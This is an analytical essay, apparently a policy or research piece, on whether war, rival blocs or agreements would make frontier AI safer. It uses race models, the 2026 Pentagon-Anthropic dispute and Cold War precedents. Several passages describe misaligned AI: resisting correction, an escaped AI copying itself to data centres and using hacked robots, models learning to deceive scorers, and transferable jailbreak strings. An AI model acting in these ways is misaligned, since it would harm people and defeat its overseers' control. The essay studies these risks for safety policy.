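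If such an agreement worked, the delay would be more useful than one caused by war. The agreement could slow the training of the most dangerous systems without taking chips from safety researchers, while a war would leave both with fewer chips. The delay could last until evaluators were satisfied, rather than until someone finished a chip factory, as it would in a war. An agreement could also reduce the overhang by letting developers increase their compute gradually instead of all at once.

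Governments have already delayed particular models without destroying anything. Anthropic suspended its new models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones.

The one real advantage of a delay caused by war is that countries can't cheat, because they can't train AI on chips that don't exist. An agreement to train smaller models could fail as the Washington Naval Treaty did, especially since software is easier to hide than a battleship. Britain used a loophole in that treaty, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left.

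Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the current race is dangerous but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead. This is a good reason to have governments and independent evaluators set the pace instead. It is a weak reason to prefer a war, because a war would give the advantage to whoever owned the most surviving chips.

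War would also make a later agreement harder. The last step of Amodei's plan requires the United States and China to cooperate and check each other's compliance, and they are unlikely to do either soon after fighting each other. If an agreement failed without a war, they could at least try again.

### The dangers that continue during a delay

Any delay, agreed or not, leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A four-year delay would mean many more such deaths.

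The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. Suppose that advanced AI, if it went well, would remove a risk of $r$ a year from other causes, such as natural pandemics. A delay of $D$ years then lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about

$$r \times D.$$

If $r$ is 0.1% and a war sets AI back by four years, the delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could easily believe that four more years of preparation would achieve that, but if the chance is 1%, the extra time would have to remove more than 40% of the risk.

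A war would also raise $r$, because it would leave nuclear-armed states more hostile to one another and governments with less money for hospitals and disease surveillance. If $r$ rose to 0.5%, the same four-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by two percentage points to break even. An agreement to slow down for four years would not raise $r$, and it could leave chips available for medical research.

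## Would governments at war build AI less carefully?

A war could give the world more time before dangerous AI arrives and still raise the risk, if governments and companies take less care in the meantime. A government that fears defeat has a strong reason to skip tests that would delay a useful weapon. But an unreliable weapon can kill its own side's soldiers, and a government with a comfortable lead has time to test. War could therefore make AI development more or less careful. The US military put speed ahead of care in 2026, and it began doing so before its war with Iran.

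### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

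Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. With a lead of 0.3, the runner-up would have to accept a disaster risk 30 percentage points higher than the leader's just to tie.

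If the leader's safety level is $s$, the runner-up can expect almost $s-\Delta$ from undercutting the leader, and $s(1-e)$ from letting the leader win. Undercutting is worthwhile if

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right),$$

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

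In this model, war raises the risk of disaster if it increases enmity by a larger factor than it increases the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If war raises enmity to 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's success and will undercut any safety level above 0.3. The leader then has to drop to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. But if the war also widens the lead to 0.6, the leader can return to a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls back to 40%.

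A war over Taiwan would probably increase both America's lead over China in AI and the enmity between the two countries. American developers would still have far more chips than Chinese developers for several years, and each country would have more to fear from the other's success. But the closest rival of each leading American company is usually another American company, and a war with China might not change the lead or the enmity between those companies. It would matter more if the government merged them into one project.

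The model can also estimate the effect of having fewer teams. If each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, the average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, so more teams mean closer races. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

as long as $\mu$ is no greater than $e$. At lower enmity the formula has an extra term, because the leader is sometimes far enough ahead to be completely safe. With $\mu$ at 1, the chances of disaster are:

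| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

A war that doubled enmity but reduced five teams to two would leave the risk almost exactly where it started.

Secrecy lowers the risk in the model. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. War would make AI projects more secret, but that might not make them safer. The teams in the model make unbiased guesses about what they don't know, while a frightened government may assume that the enemy is about to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

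### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes several simplifying assumptions, for example that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that nobody is uncertain about how safe a project is. The second assumption matters a great deal for AI. The leading team in the model knows that a safety level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster, and uses its whole lead to reduce that chance. Real developers can't measure their safety level, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would take few precautions however far ahead it was.

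The model also assumes that safety only holds a team back. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a team needs some safety for its AI to work in the real world. One suggested adding a government regulator to the model. In peacetime, a regulator could set a minimum safety level for every company in a country, but it could not bind a foreign enemy, and in a war the government itself might be rushing to build AI.

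The teams in the model also can't attack each other. A real runner-up could try to sabotage the leader instead of taking more risks with its own AI.

### Would a bigger lead buy more safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead of China, partly because with a healthy lead it could give up some of its advantage to spend time on alignment. This is the third case in the model, where a wider lead makes up for greater enmity.

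Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing to build AI might lose the race, provoke a war, or see its AI escape human control. The danger of war arises partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its chances of winning. They are less sure that a country would attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

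They think the third danger could be the worst. A race would leave less time for alignment and take money and people away from safety research. It would also make projects more secret and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

They raise three objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would neither attack before the United States reached superintelligence nor resist afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. Finally, a lead is useful only if the government uses it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. This last objection is especially strong in wartime, when a government would be tempted to use any lead in AI to win the war.

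Rendall and colleagues doubt that an all-out race has begun. China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it put winning above everything else. If an all-out race has not begun, war could do more harm than it would during one, because it could turn commercial competition into a military race.

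They also suggest that a country could share its safety methods with its rivals, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In the race model, this would stop working at an enmity of 1, when a team has no reason to help make a rival's AI safer. At an enmity of 0.5, a team still gets something from a rival's success, so it is better off if the rival's AI is safer. Some officials might go further and prefer a disaster to defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Still, the Soviet example suggests that even bitter enemies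 can care about each other's safety when an accident would hurt them both.

### From battlefield pressure to loss of control

Even a small war could make loss of control of AI more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which at least one side is not a great power. These include the 2026 Iran war but would not include a war between the United States and China.

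They mapped how such conflicts could lead to a war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism or loss of control of AI. Where they had enough evidence, they broke the risk into factors that multiply together. To assess escalation, for example, they multiplied the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates and that attempts to calm it fail. They judged how likely AI was to raise each factor, but not by how much. For these judgements they used British intelligence analysts' probability scale, in which phrases such as "likely" stand for ranges of percentages.

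They call loss of control the most speculative of their three subjects. They gave no probabilities for it because numbers would have implied too much precision, and described three routes instead.

First, war could increase the pressure to deploy AI. An army short of time and people might use a system before anyone has tested it properly. This depends on whether safety measures really reduce speed or performance, and whether commanders fear defeat more than a malfunction. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition already creates.

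A government at war might also give AI wider powers. If it had lost many officials and officers, it could let AI systems read its secret files, issue commands or act without human approval. A misaligned system could then do more damage. The case is strongest for fragile states in long wars. But AI could equally help the remaining officials keep better records and supervise more closely.

War could also make a failing AI system harder to notice and stop. Inspectors might be unable to enter the war zone, and they might struggle to tell whether the AI, its operators or the enemy had caused a problem. Even if they found the cause, there might be no one with the authority or physical access to shut the system down. Different armies' AI systems could also interact in untested ways. Better satellite imagery could make signs of trouble easier to see, but it would not help anyone reach the system.

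All three routes require smaller states or armed groups to have AI capable enough to be dangerous, perhaps through open-weight models. A great power is more likely to have such systems already, so the same pressures could be more dangerous there, although it also has more engineers and officials to supervise those systems.

### What the US military did in 2026

The US armed forces offer the best recent evidence on whether military leaders put speed ahead of care. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

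Hegseth also wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

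Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how quickly the military adopts AI rather than how reliable the AI is. This is mostly fair, since Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment, although he also asked for measures of how much AI helped with missions. His phrase "imperfect alignment" is less clear. It may refer to everyday errors rather than AI that pursues its own aims, but the order to move faster would apply to both.

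The strategy came about seven weeks before the United States attacked Iran, so the war did not cause it. The fear of a future war, or of falling behind a rival, was enough to produce it. This makes it harder to argue that peace would keep military AI safe, but it also means an actual war might add less danger than it first seems.

There is little public evidence about how the US military used AI in the Iran war. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official, US forces used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran. That does not establish what Grok did, such as choosing targets or summarising reports, or how often it was wrong. Anthropic's Claude had also been sorting and analysing information in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir. It was probably still doing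 so when the war began, because the Pentagon did not order its removal until March.

### The dispute over limits on use

The order to remove Claude followed a dispute about what the military could do with it. Anthropic had close ties to the US military, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth wanted every AI contract to allow "any lawful use".

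On 24 February, days before the war, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

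Two courts disagreed about whether the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that it had, and struck down a parallel designation under another law. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

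Anthropic and Hegseth both said they wanted reliable AI, but they meant different things by it. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A commander wants a system that follows orders, while a safety researcher also wants it to stop when an order, or its own understanding of the order, would lead to disaster. A wartime government is likely to pay for a system that follows orders and may regard its stopping as a defect.

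The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by 10 September, and had switched Maven months earlier. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

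Having several suppliers protects the military if one of them fails. But it also weakens any company that wants to set limits on use, because the military can turn to a competitor. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will have noticed. This resembles the runner-up's choice in the race model, except that the companies are competing over limits on use rather than how fast they can build AI. But Anthropic kept its limits, and one court protected its right to argue for them while the country was at war.

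The pressure to use AI also reached ordinary military staff. One official told Vincent that subordinates had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. But another complained that GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, and that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. For this official at least, military AI could do less than civilian AI, the opposite of what Kempkey and colleagues fear. Slow bureaucracy seems a more likely reason than caution, and Hegseth is trying to remove that bureaucracy.

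### Could the atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that people in a desperate race can still take time to check whether their work could cause a catastrophe. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. If the reaction sustained itself, it could burn the whole atmosphere.

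Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior manager on the project. Compton later wrote that they agreed never to build the bomb unless the physicists could firmly rule out this possibility. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. Further calculations showed that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

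The physicists took the danger seriously even though they feared that Nazi Germany might build a bomb first. But a few theorists could check for it with pen and paper while everyone else kept working, so the check hardly affected the race. Testing a frontier model, by contrast, takes scarce chips and skilled people, and can delay the model's use. AI researchers also have no equation that could show a new system to be safe.

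Nuclear physicists could make serious mistakes too. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add little to the explosion. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A similar mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

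The Manhattan Project took less care over smaller dangers. It did not warn people living near the first test site in New Mexico about the explosion or evacuate them, and fallout drifted over their homes. A wartime AI project might likewise check carefully for the risk of human extinction while accepting accidents that would be scandalous in peacetime.

The Manhattan Project kept racing after its main rival had dropped out. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project on moral grounds, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work sped up. In the race model's terms, the leader learned that it was far ahead but did not use its lead to be more careful. Japan was still fighting, and by then the bomb's purpose had shifted from defence against a German bomb to ending the war.

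### Would armies insist on reliable AI?

Armed forces can be very careful when a failure would hurt them. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s, with strict training and inspections, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. A commander who has watched an AI system attack the wrong target will not want to use it again. Kempkey and colleagues accept that such reluctance could make armies slower to adopt unpredictable AI during a war.

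But armies often learn about a system's faults by using it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The highly automated Patriot system had misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and its crews had learned to trust it. The army could investigate those mistakes and change its procedures. This kind of trial and error works when failures are visible and limited, but it would not work for an AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction, because there might be no chance to fix the system after its first serious failure.

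### Fewer projects and better security

War could also make AI safer by bringing it under government control. A government could merge competing companies into one project so they stop racing one another. In the race model, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67% when enmity is 1. A single project could also pool the companies' safety researchers and give them all access to the best models.

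Better security would help protect the leader's advantage. In the model, if a rival stole enough of the leader's work to halve a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 85% at an enmity of 1. Companies alone probably can't protect their AI models from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that such security was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

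Government control does not guarantee secrecy, though. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and isolated laboratories, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design. An AI model would be easier to steal in one respect, because a thief who copied its files would have the working system and not just a description of how to build it.

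Strict secrecy would also shut out independent researchers and prevent staff from warning the public about a system they thought was dangerous. A government could give security clearances to outside evaluators, but it would need to choose them and protect their independence before a war began, because an official with wartime orders to remove barriers might see them as one.

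## Would rival blocs be safer than one connected industry?

Rival blocs would be safer than one connected industry if each could contain the other's failures, but more dangerous if a failure in either could harm everyone. They therefore probably protect better against a seizure of power, which a rival can resist, than against loss of control of AI, whose effects may cross borders.

### Why blocs might be safer

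If everyone relies on the same technology, a single flaw can harm everyone. Developers in separate blocs would use different chips, data and safety methods, so they would be less likely to build the same flaw into their systems. For example, the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a type whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled. Most Western reactors did not have this flaw, because boiling reduces their power.

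Each bloc could also stop the other from dominating the world. A commission that advises the US Congress has proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would attack it rather than wait to take American orders. A rival bloc would do less to protect people whose own government used AI to make its rule permanent. The West limited Soviet power abroad for four decades without freeing Soviet citizens. Two blocs would also mean two governments that might try to make their rule permanent with AI.

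A third argument is that developers with fewer customers could afford only smaller projects. This effect would probably be small. If AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, a company that lost 30% of its revenue and cut its computing power by the same share would fall less than five months behind. American developers already sell little in China, and governments might replace any lost revenue with subsidies.

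### Why blocs might be more dangerous

A split could lead to more AI projects. Europe and India mostly rely on American or Chinese technology today, but they might pay for frontier models of their own if they feared losing access to both. Each new project would be another chance for something to go badly wrong.

Developers would also learn less from one another's mistakes. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as Chernobyl's, suffered a partial meltdown that revealed some of the design's dangers. Soviet authorities kept the details from operators at other plants. When Chernobyl exploded eleven years later, the rest of the world found out because a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A government that caught its best AI model deceiving testers might be just as secretive, and the other bloc might then repeat the mistake.

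Mutual suspicion would add to the danger, because developers who fear a rival's success take fewer precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

### How failures combine

Suppose each of two blocs runs one AI project, and each project has a 10% chance of failing catastrophically, independently of the other. If either failure would doom everyone, the chance of catastrophe is

$$1 - (1-0.1)^2 = 19\%.$$

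If the world is doomed only when both projects fail, the chance is $0.1^2$, or 1%.

Now compare the two blocs with a single worldwide project that has a 10% risk. If either failure is enough, the blocs are safer only if each project's risk $p$ satisfies

$$1-(1-p)^2 < 0.1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1-\sqrt{0.9} \approx 5.1\%.$$

If one bloc's failure is enough to cause disaster, each bloc would need about half the single project's risk to match its safety, despite learning less from the other's research. If disaster requires both to fail, the blocs are safer as long as each has a risk below about 32%, which is about three times the single project's risk.

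Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let $h$ be the chance that, when one project fails, the other bloc manages to contain the damage. The chance of catastrophe is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)(1-h).$$

With $p$ at 10%, this equals the single project's 10% when $h$ is exactly 50%, and the break-even point is the same for any $p$. If one of two projects would fail, a world that built only one would pick the bad one half the time. So if splitting the industry doesn't change how risky each project is, two blocs are safer than one project only if they can contain each other's failures more than half the time.

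An AI system that had escaped human control would be hard to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how it might copy itself to data centres around the world, steal money as North Korea's hackers do, and use hacked robots to release biological weapons. The other bloc's AI could help to find and fight it. But a virus could still cross a border that was closed to trade, and if the blocs used incompatible chips, a capable AI could rewrite its own software to run on both. For a system that dangerous, $h$ is probably below a half.

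Rival blocs would make it harder for a government to dominate the world, because it would have to overcome an opponent with its own AI and nuclear weapons. Here $h$ could be well above a half if the blocs were evenly matched, but at present they are not, because China has far less compute than the United States.

Today's industry already has more than two leading projects. If five projects each have an independent 5.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 23%. A split could lower that figure if each government merged its companies into one project, or raise it if more countries started their own.

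### How independent would the two blocs be?

Projects that copy each other's methods are likely to fail in similar ways. Let $q$ be the chance that the second project fails if the first one does. The chance that both fail is $pq$, and the chance that at least one fails is $2p - pq$. With $p$ at 10%, the chance of catastrophe is:

| Chance that the second project fails if the first does | If either failure is enough | If both must fail |
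|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 100% (they always fail together) | 10% | 10% |

Different AI designs in rival blocs reduce the risk only when the world could survive the failure of one design. If a hidden fault disabled the AI that one bloc's hospitals used, the other bloc's AI would still work. But if a single runaway system could kill everyone, a second design would add another way for that to happen.

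American and Chinese models are currently far from independent. Nearly all use the transformer design and learn from much of the same internet text, and some developers train their models on the answers of rivals' models. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

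Copying can also spread weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked up to 88% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable partly because one of the open-weight models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

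A split would make the two industries more different over time, as they used different chips and stopped copying each other. But it would not erase the methods they already share. Any AI trained to earn high scores may learn to deceive whoever does the scoring, largely regardless of its design, so both industries might have this problem.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation.

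One argument is that if a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate them. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project, and a government that expects them to succeed has little reason to start.

The sabotage could start quietly, with spies finding out what the rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the rival's power and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and insiders could still get at them.

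They suggest three ways to stop such attacks from growing into a wider war. Governments could agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals check which centres are used to develop dangerous models and which only serve customers.

One objection is that nobody knows when to attack, because AI is improving gradually, without a signal as clear as a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI that does AI research without people. Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development, but no government is publicly known to have attacked a developer for that reason.

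A government could also attack by mistake. Suppose that each of two rivals has a 1% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to build superintelligence. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Sabotage may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly started a much larger nuclear programme. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places, and as algorithms improve, it will need fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

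The threat to bomb data centres also has to be believable, and one nuclear power might not dare to carry it out against another. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably be enough. But a secret ability to hack a rival doesn't deter it, and a rival that learns about the weakness can fix it.

Sabotage looks more useful for getting governments to negotiate than for keeping a lasting peace. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since they do not expect the stand-off to last for decades and hope that fear of attack will persuade states to accept inspections.

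### Could rival blocs check an agreement?

Two countries that agreed to limit AI development would each want proof that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to get that proof, assuming that a powerful government might try to cheat. Most of the methods start with locating the AI chips.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology, but it covers only the chips that a country declares. To find out whether the country has others, inspectors would also have to know how many chips the factories had made and where those chips had gone.

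Hidden chips matter because even a small share of the world's compute can train a powerful model. If a country hides $N$ chips, each doing $r$ useful calculations a second, then in $T$ seconds it can use

$$F = N \times r \times T$$

calculations for secret training. An H100 does roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second during training. If a country hid 57,000 of them, about 0.1% of the world's expected AI compute at the end of 2026, it could do about $7 \times 10^{26}$ calculations in a year. That is about 35 times as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

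Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A single building with 57,000 chips would need tens of megawatts and would be hard to disguise, but fifty smaller sites might look like ordinary data centres. Tracking the chips therefore seems more reliable.

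Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes $t$ seconds proves that the chip is within

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

of the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip less than 150 kilometres away. To prove which chip is replying, each one needs a secret digital key. If a government extracted the key, it could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

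Inspectors would also want to know what the declared chips were doing. Under one proposal, data centres would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would re-run some of the jobs to see if the results match. They would need to do this in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak secrets.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data. It could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model, because training requires the chips to keep exchanging updates that can run to terabytes. Data centres could limit connections this way with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

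A secure processor attached to each chip could do more, such as saving snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

A split would weaken some of these methods more than others:

| Method | What it needs | After a split |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras at declared data centres | Access to the sites | Still possible |
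| Counting chips as factories make them | Access to every advanced fab | Each bloc must open its fabs to the other |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that both sides trust | Much harder |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Access to the equipment | Still possible |
| Re-running declared jobs | A data centre that both sides trust | Harder |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff who can speak safely | Possible, but riskier for staff |

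As long as TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, its records could help inspectors account for most of them. If each bloc made all its own chips, inspectors would have no common supplier's records to use. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating AI compute in fewer countries, but also encourage China to build factories that outsiders cannot see into.

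Even with a shared supply chain, most of these methods were years from being ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024. They still thought an early agreement was possible, because governments that badly wanted one could give inspectors more access to make up for the missing technology.

### What did rival blocs manage during the Cold War?

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reduce several nuclear dangers while they were enemies. They set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, the two countries and many others negotiated a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. In 1989, nuclear operators from East and West founded an association to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from accidents.

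Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories to verify compliance.

Their agreement on biological weapons went differently. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Some Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

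Inspectors can count AI chips much as they counted missiles, but a trained model is easier to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. An agreement to limit large data centres would therefore be more likely to survive between rival blocs than a promise not to use AI for a forbidden purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that inspectors should not rely on hardware alone.

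Rivals found it easiest to cooperate on accidents that neither side wanted, but often only after a crisis or disaster. The direct line between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis, which could have ended in nuclear war, and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl. After a serious AI accident, it might be too late for similar agreements.

### Where do talks between the United States and China stand?

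American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

China and the US held their first round of talks on AI in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but a trade dispute could interrupt the talks on AI.

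Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

The incident channel could fill one of the most dangerous gaps between rival blocs, but much of it remains undecided. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly as of mid-November who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected negotiators to discuss which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and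 what should happen if it didn't. They would first have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could then share some safety knowledge without revealing how they build their models. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place.

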